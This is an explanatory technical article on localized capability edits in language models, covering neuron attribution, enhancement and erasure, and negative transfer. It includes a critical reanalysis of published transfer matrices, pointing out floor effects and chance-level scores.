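# Negative transfer in localized capability edits: when tuning one task's neurons lowers performance on related datasets

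## What a localized capability edit is and how it can affect other tasks

A localized capability edit changes a small part of a language model to raise or lower one ability, such as arithmetic, while leaving its other abilities unchanged. The editor estimates which components matter most for a chosen task, then alters only those. But a language model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every task, so an edit made for one dataset can also change the score on another. When it lowers that score, researchers call the effect negative transfer. This can happen even between datasets that appear to need the same skill or that depend on many of the same components.

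### Neurons, attention heads and gradients

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of numbers called the hidden state. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and a feed-forward network, and both add their output to the hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

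The feed-forward network handles each token separately. If k is the vector that enters it, its output is

m = W_out σ(W_in k),

where W_in and W_out are matrices of weights and σ is a fixed non-linear function. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, define a neuron as one row of W_in. Multiplying that row by k gives a single number, the neuron's activation, which is large when the input matches the pattern in the row. W_out has one column for each neuron, and the network adds that column to the hidden state in proportion to σ of the activation. Setting the activation to zero removes this contribution, since the usual choices of σ map zero to zero.

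*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines "neuron" more broadly, as any row or column of a projection matrix, including the matrices in the attention module. By this definition, Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons. A claim that an edit changed "0.1% of neurons" therefore means different things in different papers.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token it can draw on, then sends a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens to the hidden state. A model has far fewer heads than neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*). Much of the evidence on removing abilities concerns heads, and it does not necessarily apply to neurons, which are much smaller units.

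Training reduces a model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answers. The gradient of the loss contains one derivative for each weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, usually with a smaller and more specialized dataset. Methods for locating neurons use the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to a neuron's activation to compute an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the answer.

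An editor can also fine-tune with most weights frozen. If θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, η for the step size and M for a mask that is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for all others, then each step is

θ ← θ − η M ∇L(θ),

with the mask multiplied in weight by weight. A small set of weights can be enough. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training only the weights that a full run would have changed gave virtually the same model as the full run, although this presupposes that somebody already knows which weights those are.

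Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also keeps the original weights frozen. It adds a pair of small matrices beside an existing weight matrix and trains only those. LoRA trains few parameters, but it does not select neurons that matter for a task, so it is not a localized edit in the sense used here.

When an edit tunes some neurons and freezes the rest of the model, the frozen layers still receive the tuned neurons' output. Any prompt that activates those neurons can therefore lead to a different answer, even if it is unrelated to the target task. This is how an edit to a fraction of one percent of a model can affect tasks that were not in the data used for tuning.

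### Enhancement and erasure

A dataset's located neurons are the small set that an attribution method marks as most important for that dataset. Enhancement fine-tunes only the located neurons on the task's training data. Erasure sets them to zero, without further training. Both operations also apply to attention heads.

Localized edits are used to enhance a capability because ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's parameters, often damages skills that the new training data do not exercise. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to improve a model in 12 languages without this damage. Tuning only the language-specific subnetworks of Llama-3.1-8B gave the largest gains in the target languages, and the summary score on general benchmarks was 63.0, compared with 63.1 for the unedited model. Tuning the full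 model substantially lowered the general scores, and tuning a random subset of neurons gave modest gains with noticeable losses elsewhere. These results are encouraging for localized edits, but a summary score can stay stable when a fall on one dataset is offset by a rise on another.

It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from choosing neurons specific to the task. Ji and colleagues tuned only "keystone neurons", which stay strongly active across general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual prompts. They report that this improved mathematical reasoning and safety more than full fine-tuning did, and preserved other abilities better. Updating very few weights may itself account for part of this protection.

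Erasing a component tests whether it is necessary for a skill, and may also be a way to remove an unwanted skill. Bair and colleagues did it for the first purpose, but their results are relevant to both. When they zeroed five heads chosen for swearing in Llama-3.1-8B, the swearing score fell by 80 points, while the average of four general benchmarks fell by only 0.5.

Hazardous knowledge proved harder to isolate. Bair and colleagues applied the same method to WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, no method they tried lowered the score by much. In two smaller Llama models, one or two heads accounted for most of the WMDP performance, but zeroing them also severely lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing one such head reduced both scores to roughly 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options,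 while scores on other general language tests held up. Bair and colleagues suggest that these heads help the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions in general, not hazardous ones specifically. Someone who tested only WMDP would have concluded that the edit had removed the dangerous knowledge.

Some components support nearly every task, so erasing them by mistake will break the model. Bair and colleagues found "universal heads" in the first layers of several models and filtered them out before erasing task-specific ones. Zeroing one universal head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its mathematics score by 81.3 points and its programming score by 63.4. Ji and colleagues zeroed 90 keystone neurons in the instruction-tuned version of that model, and its scores on all four of their capability benchmarks fell to zero. Zeroing 90 random neurons had little effect (MMLU fell from 0.713 to 0.706).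 *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports a similar collapse in code models across C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript after 14,304 language-agnostic neurons, about 1% of the total, were removed.

Erasing components sometimes raises scores. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for sets of at most three heads whose removal would improve a task, and tested each set on questions not used in the search. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, whose arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5% without any training. An intact component can evidently interfere with a task, which makes it less surprising that strengthening a component for one task might lower performance on another.

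### Transfer effects and negative transfer

A transfer effect is the change in a model's score on one dataset, in percentage points, after an edit made for another dataset. A transfer matrix lists these effects, with a row for each dataset the model was edited for and a column for each dataset it was tested on. Negative transfer is a transfer effect below zero.

Take an invented model that scores 40% on a set of sums and 60% on a set of word problems. Enhancement for sums brings the two scores to 52% and 57%. Starting again from the unedited model, enhancement for word problems brings them to 40% and 69%. The matrix is then:

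| Edited for | Tested on sums | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | +12 | −3 |
| Word problems | 0 | +9 |

The +12 and +9 are the effects of each edit on its own dataset, so they are not transfer. The −3 is negative transfer from sums to word problems. An editor who checked only the +12 and +9 would miss it and consider both edits successful. The effect in the opposite direction is zero, since the definition allows the two directions to differ.

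A mathematical example shows how changing one component can help one task and harm another. Nguyen and colleagues built a small attention model with two tasks, in which U, V and W are random signs (+1 or −1). The correct answer is bV for task A, whose input also contains U as a distraction, and aU + cW for task B. A model trained equally on both tasks must use a single coefficient for U. The best coefficient is 0 for task A and a for task B, so the best compromise under squared error is a/2, which leaves each task with an error of a²/4. If one head carries this coefficient, zeroing that head reduces task A's error to 0 and raises task B's to a². Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in this model, training does concentrate the feature on which the tasks conflict in particular heads. They do not claim to have shown that this happened in SmolLM3.

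Transfer-learning researchers used the term "negative transfer" well before anyone edited located neurons. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, use it for cases where knowledge from a less related source task hurts performance on a target task, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) define it similarly in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*. In that setting, the model usually still learns the target task, and its performance is compared with that of a model that learns the task without the source. *Mitigate Negative Transfer with Similarity Heuristic Lifelong Prompt Tuning* (2024) gives a typical example. A prompt learned on Yahoo, a text-classification dataset, served as the starting point for RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and accuracy on RTE fell from 78.67% to 73.33%. A localized edit normally involves no training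 on the second dataset, and the edited model is compared with the unedited one.

Some authors use "negative transfer" more broadly, for any fall below the untuned model's performance. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (Nair and Tao, 2026) includes falls on the task the model was trained for. For example, full fine-tuning on OrcaMath, a set of mathematics problems, lowered the accuracy of the small model SmolLM2-360M on OrcaMath from 11.5% to 9.2%. This is a failed edit, but not negative transfer in the narrower sense. The same training did cause negative transfer in the narrower sense in Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose accuracy rose from 25.0% to 35.6% on OrcaMath but fell from 24.26% to 22.52% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

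When an edit is meant to erase an unwanted ability, lower performance on a second dataset that requires that ability is the intended result, and unchanged performance there suggests that the ability remains. If the second dataset only shares neurons with the first and doesn't require the ability, lower performance is unintended damage.

### Three meanings of "correlation" between datasets

Calling two datasets correlated can mean that both need the same ability, that the neurons located for them overlap, or that an edit for one changes the score on the other. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from assuming that one of these claims implies another.

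Datasets are related if they require some of the same abilities. One can judge this before any edit, from what the questions require. The judgement is rougher than dataset names suggest, because benchmark scores mask the mix of skills that a task requires, as Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmark Profiling*. For instance, Huang and colleagues hold that their mathematics and sentiment datasets both require language comprehension and some skill with multiple-choice questions, which would make the two partly related.

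Neuron overlap is the share of located neurons that two datasets have in common. It is the same in both directions, and it depends on the model and the method used to locate the neurons. Huang and colleagues attribute the overlap they find between mathematics and sentiment to abilities that both tasks require. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the overlap, and a shared question format might produce a similar pattern.

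A transfer effect, by contrast, is an experimental result with both a sign and a direction. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024), by Leng and Xiong, measures it separately from similarity inside the model. They tune only the neurons specific to one task, score the model on that task and on others, and then measure how strongly parameter similarity correlates with the scores.

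Two tasks sometimes require a similar ability, share components and are affected by the same edit. Bair and colleagues found that zeroing heads chosen on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and the score on a separate arithmetic dataset by 60.2. Zeroing heads chosen on the arithmetic dataset lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Two of the top five heads were the same for both datasets.

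*Sharing to learn and learning to share* (2021) notes that related tasks can have contradictory requirements, so that improving one hinders the other. In *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026), for example, a model became slightly worse at detecting emotions after further tuning on sentiment, though both tasks concern feeling expressed in text. The proposed explanation is that a simple positive-or-negative distinction interfered with a finer set of emotion labels.

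Fine-tuning on one task does not necessarily help another task that relies on the same components. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared 24 pairs of tasks chosen to be dissimilar, such as sentiment classification and translation. Fine-tuning on one task generally lowered performance on the other, and the loss tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of their important components.

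Similar weight changes also may not mean that training on one task will help with another. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) compares task vectors, which are the changes that training on a task makes to a model's weights. The vectors for the two roles in the word game Taboo were similar overall, yet training for either role did not help with the other. Other pairs of tasks transferred in only one direction, which a symmetric measure of similarity cannot show.

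The studies of emotion detection, dissimilar tasks and dialogue games did not tune only located neurons. They show that two datasets can share one of the properties without sharing another, but not how often this happens after a localized edit. The relevant cases are those where two datasets need the same ability or share located neurons, but the transfer effect is zero or negative.

### The five datasets

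Huang and colleagues tested their edits on five datasets, which they describe as follows:

- GSM8K contains about 8,000 elementary mathematics problems with worked solutions.
- MetaMath is a second collection of mathematics problems.
- Emotion consists of short texts, such as social media posts, with labels for the emotion expressed.
- IMDB consists of film reviews with ratings, for judging whether a review is favourable.
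- Code25K contains about 25,000 pieces of program code, for generation and completion.

Huang and colleagues cite a paper on acoustic data for Code25K, so the dataset's origin is unclear. Code25K is also the only programming dataset in the set. An edit for GSM8K can be tested on MetaMath, and an edit for Emotion on IMDB, but there is no second programming dataset on which to check whether an edit for Code25K affects performance on programming in general.

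## Locating a task's neurons and tuning only those

Huang and colleagues chose the neurons for their edits with a procedure they call Commonality Neuron Localization. It computes an attribution score for every feed-forward neuron, averages each neuron's scores over a dataset and selects the neurons with extreme averages.

### Computing the attribution score

Each example in the dataset has a prompt and a correct answer of Y tokens. The procedure treats each answer token as a separate prediction. For token m, the model receives the prompt and the correct answer tokens before it, so an early mistake cannot affect later predictions. P_m is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and a_m is the neuron's activation at the last token of the input.

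The derivative of P_m with respect to the activation measures how sensitive the prediction is to the neuron, but it can mislead. A neuron may already have pushed the probability close to 1. A slightly larger activation then makes no difference, although the prediction might fail without the neuron. Integrated gradients avoid this problem. Starting from zero, one raises the activation to a_m in equal steps, computes the derivative at each step, and multiplies the average derivative by a_m. The score of a neuron is

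score = mean over examples of (1/Y) Σ_m (a_m / S) Σ_n ∂P_m(n a_m / S)/∂a,

where m runs from 1 to Y, n runs from 0 to S, and P_m(v) is the probability when the activation has the value v. Huang and colleagues set S to 19. Dividing by Y gives every example the same weight, however long its answer.

With infinitely many steps, the term for each token would equal P_m(a_m) − P_m(0), the probability lost by setting that one activation to zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 and the derivative rises linearly from 0.02 to 0.08 as the activation goes from 0 to 2. The exact probability lost is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. The formula gives 0.105 because it adds up 20 derivatives but divides by 19. An error this small hardly affects which neurons stand out.

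The score therefore estimates the effect of erasing one neuron at one position. Erasing the whole set silences many neurons at every token, and their separate effects need not add up. Enhancement is even further from what the score measures, since a neuron can matter for an answer without being a good place to train. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase et al. (2023) similarly found that they could change individual facts by editing weights other than the ones localization methods identified.

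Averaging over a dataset is the main change from earlier work, which looked for the neurons behind single facts. When Huang and colleagues reworded a fact, the older method located neurons that overlapped by only 37.3% between wordings (their introduction gives 27.5%). Zeroing those neurons lowered the probability of the right answer in 72.4% of samples, less often than zeroing random neurons did (82.6%). An average over hundreds of examples should depend much less on the wording of any one of them.

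### From scores to a mask

As printed, the rule for the mask is

mask = 1 if |score − mean| > σ × variance, otherwise 0,

where the mean and variance are those of all neurons' scores. Here σ is a multiplier that the editor chooses, unrelated to the non-linear function in the feed-forward network. The default is 6.

An invented model with six neurons shows how the rule behaves:

| Neuron | Score | Distance from the mean |
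|---|---|---|
| A | +0.12 | 0.11 |
| B | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| E | +0.02 | 0.01 |
| F | −0.08 | 0.09 |

The mean is 0.01, the variance about 0.0035 and the standard deviation about 0.059. A multiplier of 6 would select no neurons, because none of six numbers can lie more than about 2.2 standard deviations from their mean, so this example sets the multiplier σ to 1. A threshold of one standard deviation then selects A and F, as it should. The printed rule, which uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, selects every neuron except B.

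The variance is also an odd choice because it makes the selection depend on the units. If one writes the same scores in percentage points (12, 1, 0 and so on), the variance becomes about 35 and no neuron passes, whereas the standard deviation still selects A and F. Attribution scores are mostly tiny changes in probability, so their variance must be far smaller than their standard deviation. The printed rule would then probably select many more neurons than the fraction of one percent that Huang and colleagues report. They may well have used the standard deviation instead, so anyone repeating the method would do well to check their released code first.

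Whichever measure of spread one uses, the absolute value puts neuron F in the mask together with A, even though F lowers the probability of the correct answer and A raises it. If their effects were additive, erasing A alone would lower that probability by 12 percentage points, while erasing both would lower it by only 4.

### Neurons that work against the answer

Opposing neurons occur in real models. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, separated supportive from inhibitory neurons by the sign of their scores and tested each group on four language tasks. To improve performance on a task without training, they doubled the activations of 100 supportive neurons or zeroed those of 100 inhibitory ones. In Llama2-7B, doubling the supportive neurons' activations raised accuracy by an average of 14.3% of its original value, and zeroing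 the inhibitory ones raised it by 10.8%. Zeroing the supportive neurons instead lowered accuracy by 42.1%, and doubling the inhibitory ones lowered it by 44.6%.

Combining the groups, still with 100 neurons in total, gave a gain of 16.7%. Li and colleagues tried mixtures from all supportive to all inhibitory and reported the best one, so this is weaker evidence that the groups matter jointly than it seems. The results for each group alone are more informative. Attention heads can also oppose an answer. Besides the gain in SmolLM3's arithmetic, Nguyen and colleagues found that removing heads gave gains of 1.3 to 6.3 points in the other 11 model-task pairs they tested.

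There is a case for keeping opposing neurons in the mask when enhancing an ability, since training can weaken them as well as strengthen the supportive ones. But they get in the way when the goal is to erase an ability, so the mask should then include only neurons with clearly positive scores, which requires no extra computation.

A neuron can also have a high positive score without being useful. Commonality Neuron Localization uses the probability of the correct token among all tokens in the vocabulary, so a neuron that makes every answer option more likely scores well. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method with this kind of score on 300 questions about named entities. Strengthening the neurons it found raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 138.9%, but also raised that of the wrong options by 106.2%. They propose scoring neurons by the correct option's probability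 relative to the other three. Strengthening the supportive neurons found this way raised the correct option's probability by 155.1% and lowered that of the wrong ones by 22.9%, so their score seems better for multiple-choice data.

### Checking that the selection is repeatable

To test whether the mask depends on the particular examples, Huang and colleagues split each dataset in two and located neurons separately on each half. If a and b are the two sets of neurons, |a| is the number in a, and |a∩b| is the number in both, then

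overlap = ½ (|a∩b|/|a| + |a∩b|/|b|),

IoU = |a∩b| / |a∪b|.

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and |a∪b| counts the neurons in at least one set. Two sets of 100 neurons that share 96 have an overlap of 96% and an IoU of 96/104, or 92.3%. IoU is the stricter measure because its denominator includes the unshared neurons from both sets.

For Llama2-7B on GSM8K, 0.14% of the feed-forward neurons were selected, or about 490 out of roughly 352,000. The overlap was 96.42% and the IoU 93.08%. Two random selections of this size would share about 0.14% of their neurons on average, so chance cannot explain the agreement. Across three models and five datasets, the lowest overlap was 83.62%, for GPT-J-6B on MetaMath.

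This shows that the method finds nearly the same neurons again when given new examples of the same kind, but learning what those neurons do requires changing them. They might carry out arithmetic, recognise the layout of the questions, or support any fluent English sentence, and neurons with any of these roles would recur in both halves. A rule that picked the most active neurons would probably repeat well too, but when Li and colleagues selected neurons by activation alone, doubling or zeroing them had almost no effect on their tasks.

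### Enhancement on the edited task

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on each dataset's training set and scored the model on its validation set. They compared three conditions, with the same optimizer and a learning rate of 0.00001:

- Located: train only the located neurons, about 0.15% of the total.
- Random: train an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. This is the random-neuron control.
- Without located: set the located neurons to zero, then train the other 99.85%.

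Each cell in the table below gives Llama2-7B's scores at the default threshold after one, five and ten epochs (passes through the training data). The unedited model's scores come from the erasure experiment.

| Condition | GSM8K | Emotion | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.00 | 17.63 | 40.80 |
| Random | 0.00 / 0.02 / 5.25 | 14.62 / 14.62 / 14.99 | 52.79 / 52.90 / 53.05 |
| Without located | 25.35 / 24.44 / 25.06 | 19.06 / 39.93 / 49.99 | 44.43 / 45.63 / 46.48 |
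| Located | 24.52 / 24.79 / 25.75 | 23.57 / 32.33 / 44.93 | 54.28 / 55.57 / 55.68 |

The best evidence that the choice of neurons matters comes from the Emotion dataset. After ten epochs, training the located neurons had raised the score by 27 points, while training random neurons had lowered it slightly. On Code25K, training the located neurons added 14.9 points and training random ones added 12.3. Most of that improvement evidently came from training some small set of neurons on code, and choosing them by attribution added less than 3 points. The results don't include the spread across different random draws, so it is hard to say how reliable even this difference is.

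The GSM8K scores need more caution. In nearly every successful condition, the score rises from 0 to only about 25%, which is the chance level for questions with four options. The mathematics data seem to be multiple-choice, though Huang and colleagues do not give the number of options. If there were four, the unedited model scored zero because it failed to answer in the expected form, and training may have taught it to name an option without teaching it any mathematics. The random-neuron results are consistent with this explanation, because at the lower threshold of 3, where the sets were larger, the score also rose from zero after one epoch to 24.31% after five.

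The "without located" condition is hard to interpret because it damages the model before training it. Zeroing the neurons located for Code25K lowered the score from 40.80 to 32.77. Training the rest of the model for ten epochs then raised it to 46.48. This gain of 13.7 points is close to the 14.9 that the located neurons gained from an undamaged start, so the low final score on this dataset may be due more to the erasure than to any inability of the other neurons to learn. On Emotion, the rest of the model recovered from 3.38 to 49.99 and ended above the located condition. At a threshold of 3, which removes more neurons, the same training reached only 19.29.

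Huang and colleagues single out two improvements, 5.17 points on the average for Llama2-7B and 9.87 points on Emotion for GPT-J-6B, but they measure both against this damaged model. A fairer comparison would freeze the located neurons at their original values and train everything else. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model would also be a useful baseline.

Even if tuning the located neurons clearly outperformed tuning random ones, that would not establish that the ability resides in the located neurons. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* addresses this problem by searching for the best possible edit at a given location, and it gives an example in which such edits appear to provide strong evidence for a localization that is wrong. The Emotion result supports only the more modest claim that the located neurons are a good place to train for that dataset.

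### Erasure on the edited task

Erasure gives a sharper contrast with random neurons. The scores after zeroing each dataset's located neurons were:

| Threshold | Llama2-7B, Emotion | Llama2-7B, Code25K | Llama2-13B, Emotion | Llama2-13B, Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.63 | 40.80 | 31.96 | 45.95 |
| σ = 12 | 10.38 | 34.11 | 2.50 | 20.48 |
| σ = 6 | 3.38 | 32.77 | 5.38 | 18.06 |
| σ = 3 | 0.00 | 25.86 | 0.33 | 21.95 |

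Zeroing the same number of random neurons never changed these scores by more than 0.25 points in the 7B model or 1.8 points in the 13B model. The located neurons clearly matter for Emotion and Code25K. The experiment cannot test whether the GSM8K neurons are necessary for mathematics, because the unedited models scored only 0.00 and 0.38 on GSM8K, leaving almost no room for a drop (a floor effect).

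It is less clear how these neurons matter. A model that had lost only its ability to recognize emotions would still guess some labels correctly. A score of exactly zero suggests that the model stopped producing usable answers, perhaps because the erasure removed a basic ability such as following the question format. Scores on other datasets provide some evidence about this.

The 13B results are also uneven, which fits the earlier point about opposing neurons. Lowering the threshold only adds neurons to the set, yet lowering it from 12 to 6 raised the Emotion score from 2.50 to 5.38, and lowering it from 6 to 3 raised the Code25K score from 18.06 to 21.95. Some of the added neurons may have been working against the answer. Interactions between neurons could also produce this pattern, and some of these small changes may be noise.

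### Choices for the editor

The threshold σ determines how many neurons change, with a lower value selecting more. After ten epochs of training, Llama2-7B scored 51.62 on Emotion with σ at 3, compared with 44.93 at 6. But the score from tuning random neurons also rose, from 14.99 to 26.79, so the advantage of tuning the located ones shrank from 30 points to 25. The default of 6 is a sensible start when the aim is to change as few neurons as possible. Another option is to fix the number of neurons in advance, so that edits for different datasets are comparable in size. Li and colleagues tried 10 to 500 neurons on commonsense questions in Llama2-7B and found that most of the benefit came by 100 to 150.

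The number of examples needed depends on the method. Huang and colleagues used between 700 and 2,400 per dataset and found that agreement between the halves levelled off as they added more. An editor can likewise stop adding examples once the split-half overlap stops rising. Li and colleagues used only five, each asked in three versions with the options shuffled, and discarded neurons that were supportive on one example and inhibitory on another. Using so few examples saves a lot of computation, but repeatability should then be checked separately. In either case, the examples used to locate neurons should be kept separate from those used in the final test.

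Heads are easier to test directly than neurons because there are far fewer of them. Using only 100 examples from GSM8K, Bair and colleagues zeroed many random groups of heads and recorded the accuracy each time. They then estimated each head's contribution with the Lasso, a regression that favours sparse solutions. This took up to 50 times fewer evaluations than removing heads one by one, and it measures accuracy, whereas an attribution score measures probability. The method assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up. The located heads were far from sufficient on their own, since a model that kept them but lost most of the others performed poorly.

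Bair and colleagues conclude that abilities are localized in heads rather than individual neurons, but the erasure results above show that a few hundred neurons can be just as critical. For removing an ability, starting with heads takes less work. Neurons allow a finer edit, and the evidence on training a located set is for neurons. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) combines the two, locating first heads and then neurons in models that process both images and text. Scaling each chosen neuron by its own learned factor worked better than scaling random neurons or using one common factor for all.

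The number of epochs should depend on how much the target task is still improving. For Llama2-7B, Code25K had nearly reached its final score after one epoch, while Emotion was still improving at ten. Further training on code would have added little more than a point, with more opportunity to disturb other tasks. The random-neuron control should run for the same number of epochs, because slow learning can look like an inability to learn after only one epoch, as the GSM8K scores at the lower threshold show.

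## Measuring the edit on other datasets: the published results and their controls

To test how an edit for one dataset affects the model's other abilities, Huang and colleagues made separate edits for GSM8K, Emotion and Code25K and tested each edited model on all five of their datasets. They made no edits for MetaMath or IMDB, so the results show, for example, whether an edit for GSM8K helps with MetaMath, but not whether an edit for MetaMath helps with GSM8K.

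### Enhancement in Llama2-7B

After enhancement, the scores of Llama2-7B changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Edited for | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | IMDB | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25 | 22 | −4.1 | 10 | 12 |
| Emotion | 24 | 25 | 26 | 35 | 12 |
| Code25K | 0 | 0 | −2.2 | −1.9 | 15 |

Three of the fifteen cells show the effect of an edit on its own dataset. Of the other twelve, five are zero or negative. The GSM8K edit lowered the Emotion score. The Code25K edit lowered the Emotion and IMDB scores and left both mathematics scores unchanged.

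The score increases are odd too. Tuning the neurons located for Emotion on short texts about feelings raised the GSM8K score by 24 points, almost as much as tuning on GSM8K itself, and raised the MetaMath score by more than the mathematics edit did. The emotion data is unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic. The mathematics and emotion edits also each raised the programming score by 12 points.

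Differences of a point or two in this matrix may be noise. The three edits' gains on their own datasets should match the ten-epoch results given earlier, but the matrix shows gains of 25, 26 and 15 points, while those results imply 25.75, 27.3 and 14.9. The first two differ even after rounding, so the matrix probably comes from a separate run or a slightly different stopping point.

### Comparison with random neurons

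Some of these changes might follow from training any small set of neurons. The random-neuron control gave these results:

| Random neurons trained on | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | IMDB | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 3.4 | −3.8 | 7.3 | 12 |
| Emotion | 0 | 0 | −2.6 | 9.1 | 12 |
| Code25K | 0 | 0 | −1.9 | 0.26 | 12 |

Subtracting this matrix from the first one isolates the effect of choosing neurons by attribution. The unedited score cancels out:

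(located − unedited) − (random − unedited) = located − random.

The comparison therefore works even for MetaMath and IMDB, for which the unedited scores are not in print. Huang and colleagues do not publish the differences below, which come from subtracting their rounded figures:

| Edited for | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | IMDB | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.8 | 18.6 | −0.3 | 2.7 | 0 |
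| Emotion | 24 | 25 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 0 |
| Code25K | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −2.2 | 3 |

The original heat maps show whole numbers for values of 10 or more, so rounding can shift some of these differences by up to one point.

Training random neurons on GSM8K lowered the Emotion score by 3.8 points, so the choice of neurons could explain only 0.3 points of the largest negative effect, the 4.1-point loss on Emotion. Training random neurons on Emotion itself lowered the score by 2.6 points, and training them on Code25K lowered it by 1.9. A small loss on Emotion seems to be a common result of training a few neurons in this model, whatever the data.

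The edited model still scored 4.1 points lower on Emotion than the unedited one. That drop counts as negative transfer, and it is what matters to someone deciding whether to use the edited model. The control only makes it unlikely that the drop came specifically from tuning the neurons located for GSM8K, so an editor who looked for a conflict between "mathematics neurons" and "emotion neurons" would probably not find the cause.

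The 12-point gains on Code25K also disappear when compared with random neurons, which produced the same gain after training on mathematics, emotions or code. The gain is therefore little evidence of programming ability in the located neurons. It may reflect a general change in how the model writes its output, but this is difficult to check because Huang and colleagues do not explain how they score code.

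MetaMath keeps 18.6 of its 22 points after the GSM8K edit, and the Emotion edit keeps nearly all its gains on the two mathematics datasets and most of its gain on IMDB. Choosing neurons by attribution clearly affected these results.

The only negative difference larger than one point is 2.2 points, for Code25K on IMDB. Tuning the located neurons lowered the score by 1.9 points, while tuning random ones raised it by 0.26. Attributing a difference this small to the located neurons would require several training runs, each with a new random set of neurons.

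A poor selection of neurons can also do far more damage than a random one. Huang and colleagues include a heat map of results for neurons chosen by the older method, which was designed for single facts. They label the operation as enhancement but don't describe the procedure. In Llama2-7B, no score rose by more than 0.05 points, and the IMDB score fell by 11 points after the GSM8K edit and by 37 after each of the other two. Random neurons never lowered the IMDB score.

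### Scores that had no room to fall

The zeros for Code25K on the mathematics datasets don't show whether the programming edit left mathematics intact, because the floor effect that limited the erasure test applies here too. The unedited Llama2-7B scored 0.00% on GSM8K, so the zero there rules out a gain but would appear whether the edit preserved the model's mathematical ability or destroyed it.

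The MetaMath result probably has the same problem. The unedited score was not published, but even erasing the neurons located for GSM8K changed it by 0 points, which is what we would expect if the score started at or near zero.

The score of zero in the editing experiment probably comes from the prompt, the answer format or the marking, rather than from a lack of mathematical ability. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same model, the 7B version, scored 14.6% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. The original GSM8K questions require a number as the answer, so guessing would earn almost nothing, and 14.6% reflects a modest but real ability. An edit could have removed this ability without changing any number in the matrix.

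The same floor affects the subtraction. If editing the located neurons and editing random neurons both leave a model with a score of zero, the difference is zero, however much damage either edit has done. The two zeros for Code25K in the subtracted matrix are therefore no evidence that the edits are harmless. Testing for harm to mathematics would first require a prompt or scoring method that gives the unedited model a score well above zero.

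### Learning mathematics or learning to answer

As described earlier, the GSM8K scores near 25% may have come from training that taught the model to name one of four options without teaching it mathematics. The same explanation could account for many of the other large gains in the matrix, but that depends on the number of options, which Huang and colleagues do not give.

Four-option versions of GSM8K exist. In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made a multiple-choice version whose wrong options came from the incorrect answers of 60 open-source models. *EQUATOR* (2025) mentions a four-option version that took 13 minutes to run on Qwen1.5-32B, compared with 7 hours for the original questions. There is no evidence that Huang and colleagues used either version, so the figure of four options remains a hypothesis.

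The GSM8K scores are consistent with guessing, which would give 25%. Excluding the runs in which random neurons barely improved, the trained Llama2-7B models scored between 23.44% and 26.31% across both thresholds and all three conditions. More epochs made little difference. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of test questions. Huang and colleagues do not state n. If it were 1,600, the number of GSM8K examples they used to locate neurons, the standard error at 25% would be about 1.1 points, and all these scores would lie within two standard errors of guessing.

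A model can score below chance if it often fails to give a usable answer. Some of the results in *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), which examines how language models answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, count invalid outputs as incorrect. If v is the share of questions that receive a valid answer and c is the share of those answers that are correct, then

score = v × c.

With c = 0.25 from random choices, a rise in v from 0 to 1 would account for the whole 25-point gain on GSM8K.

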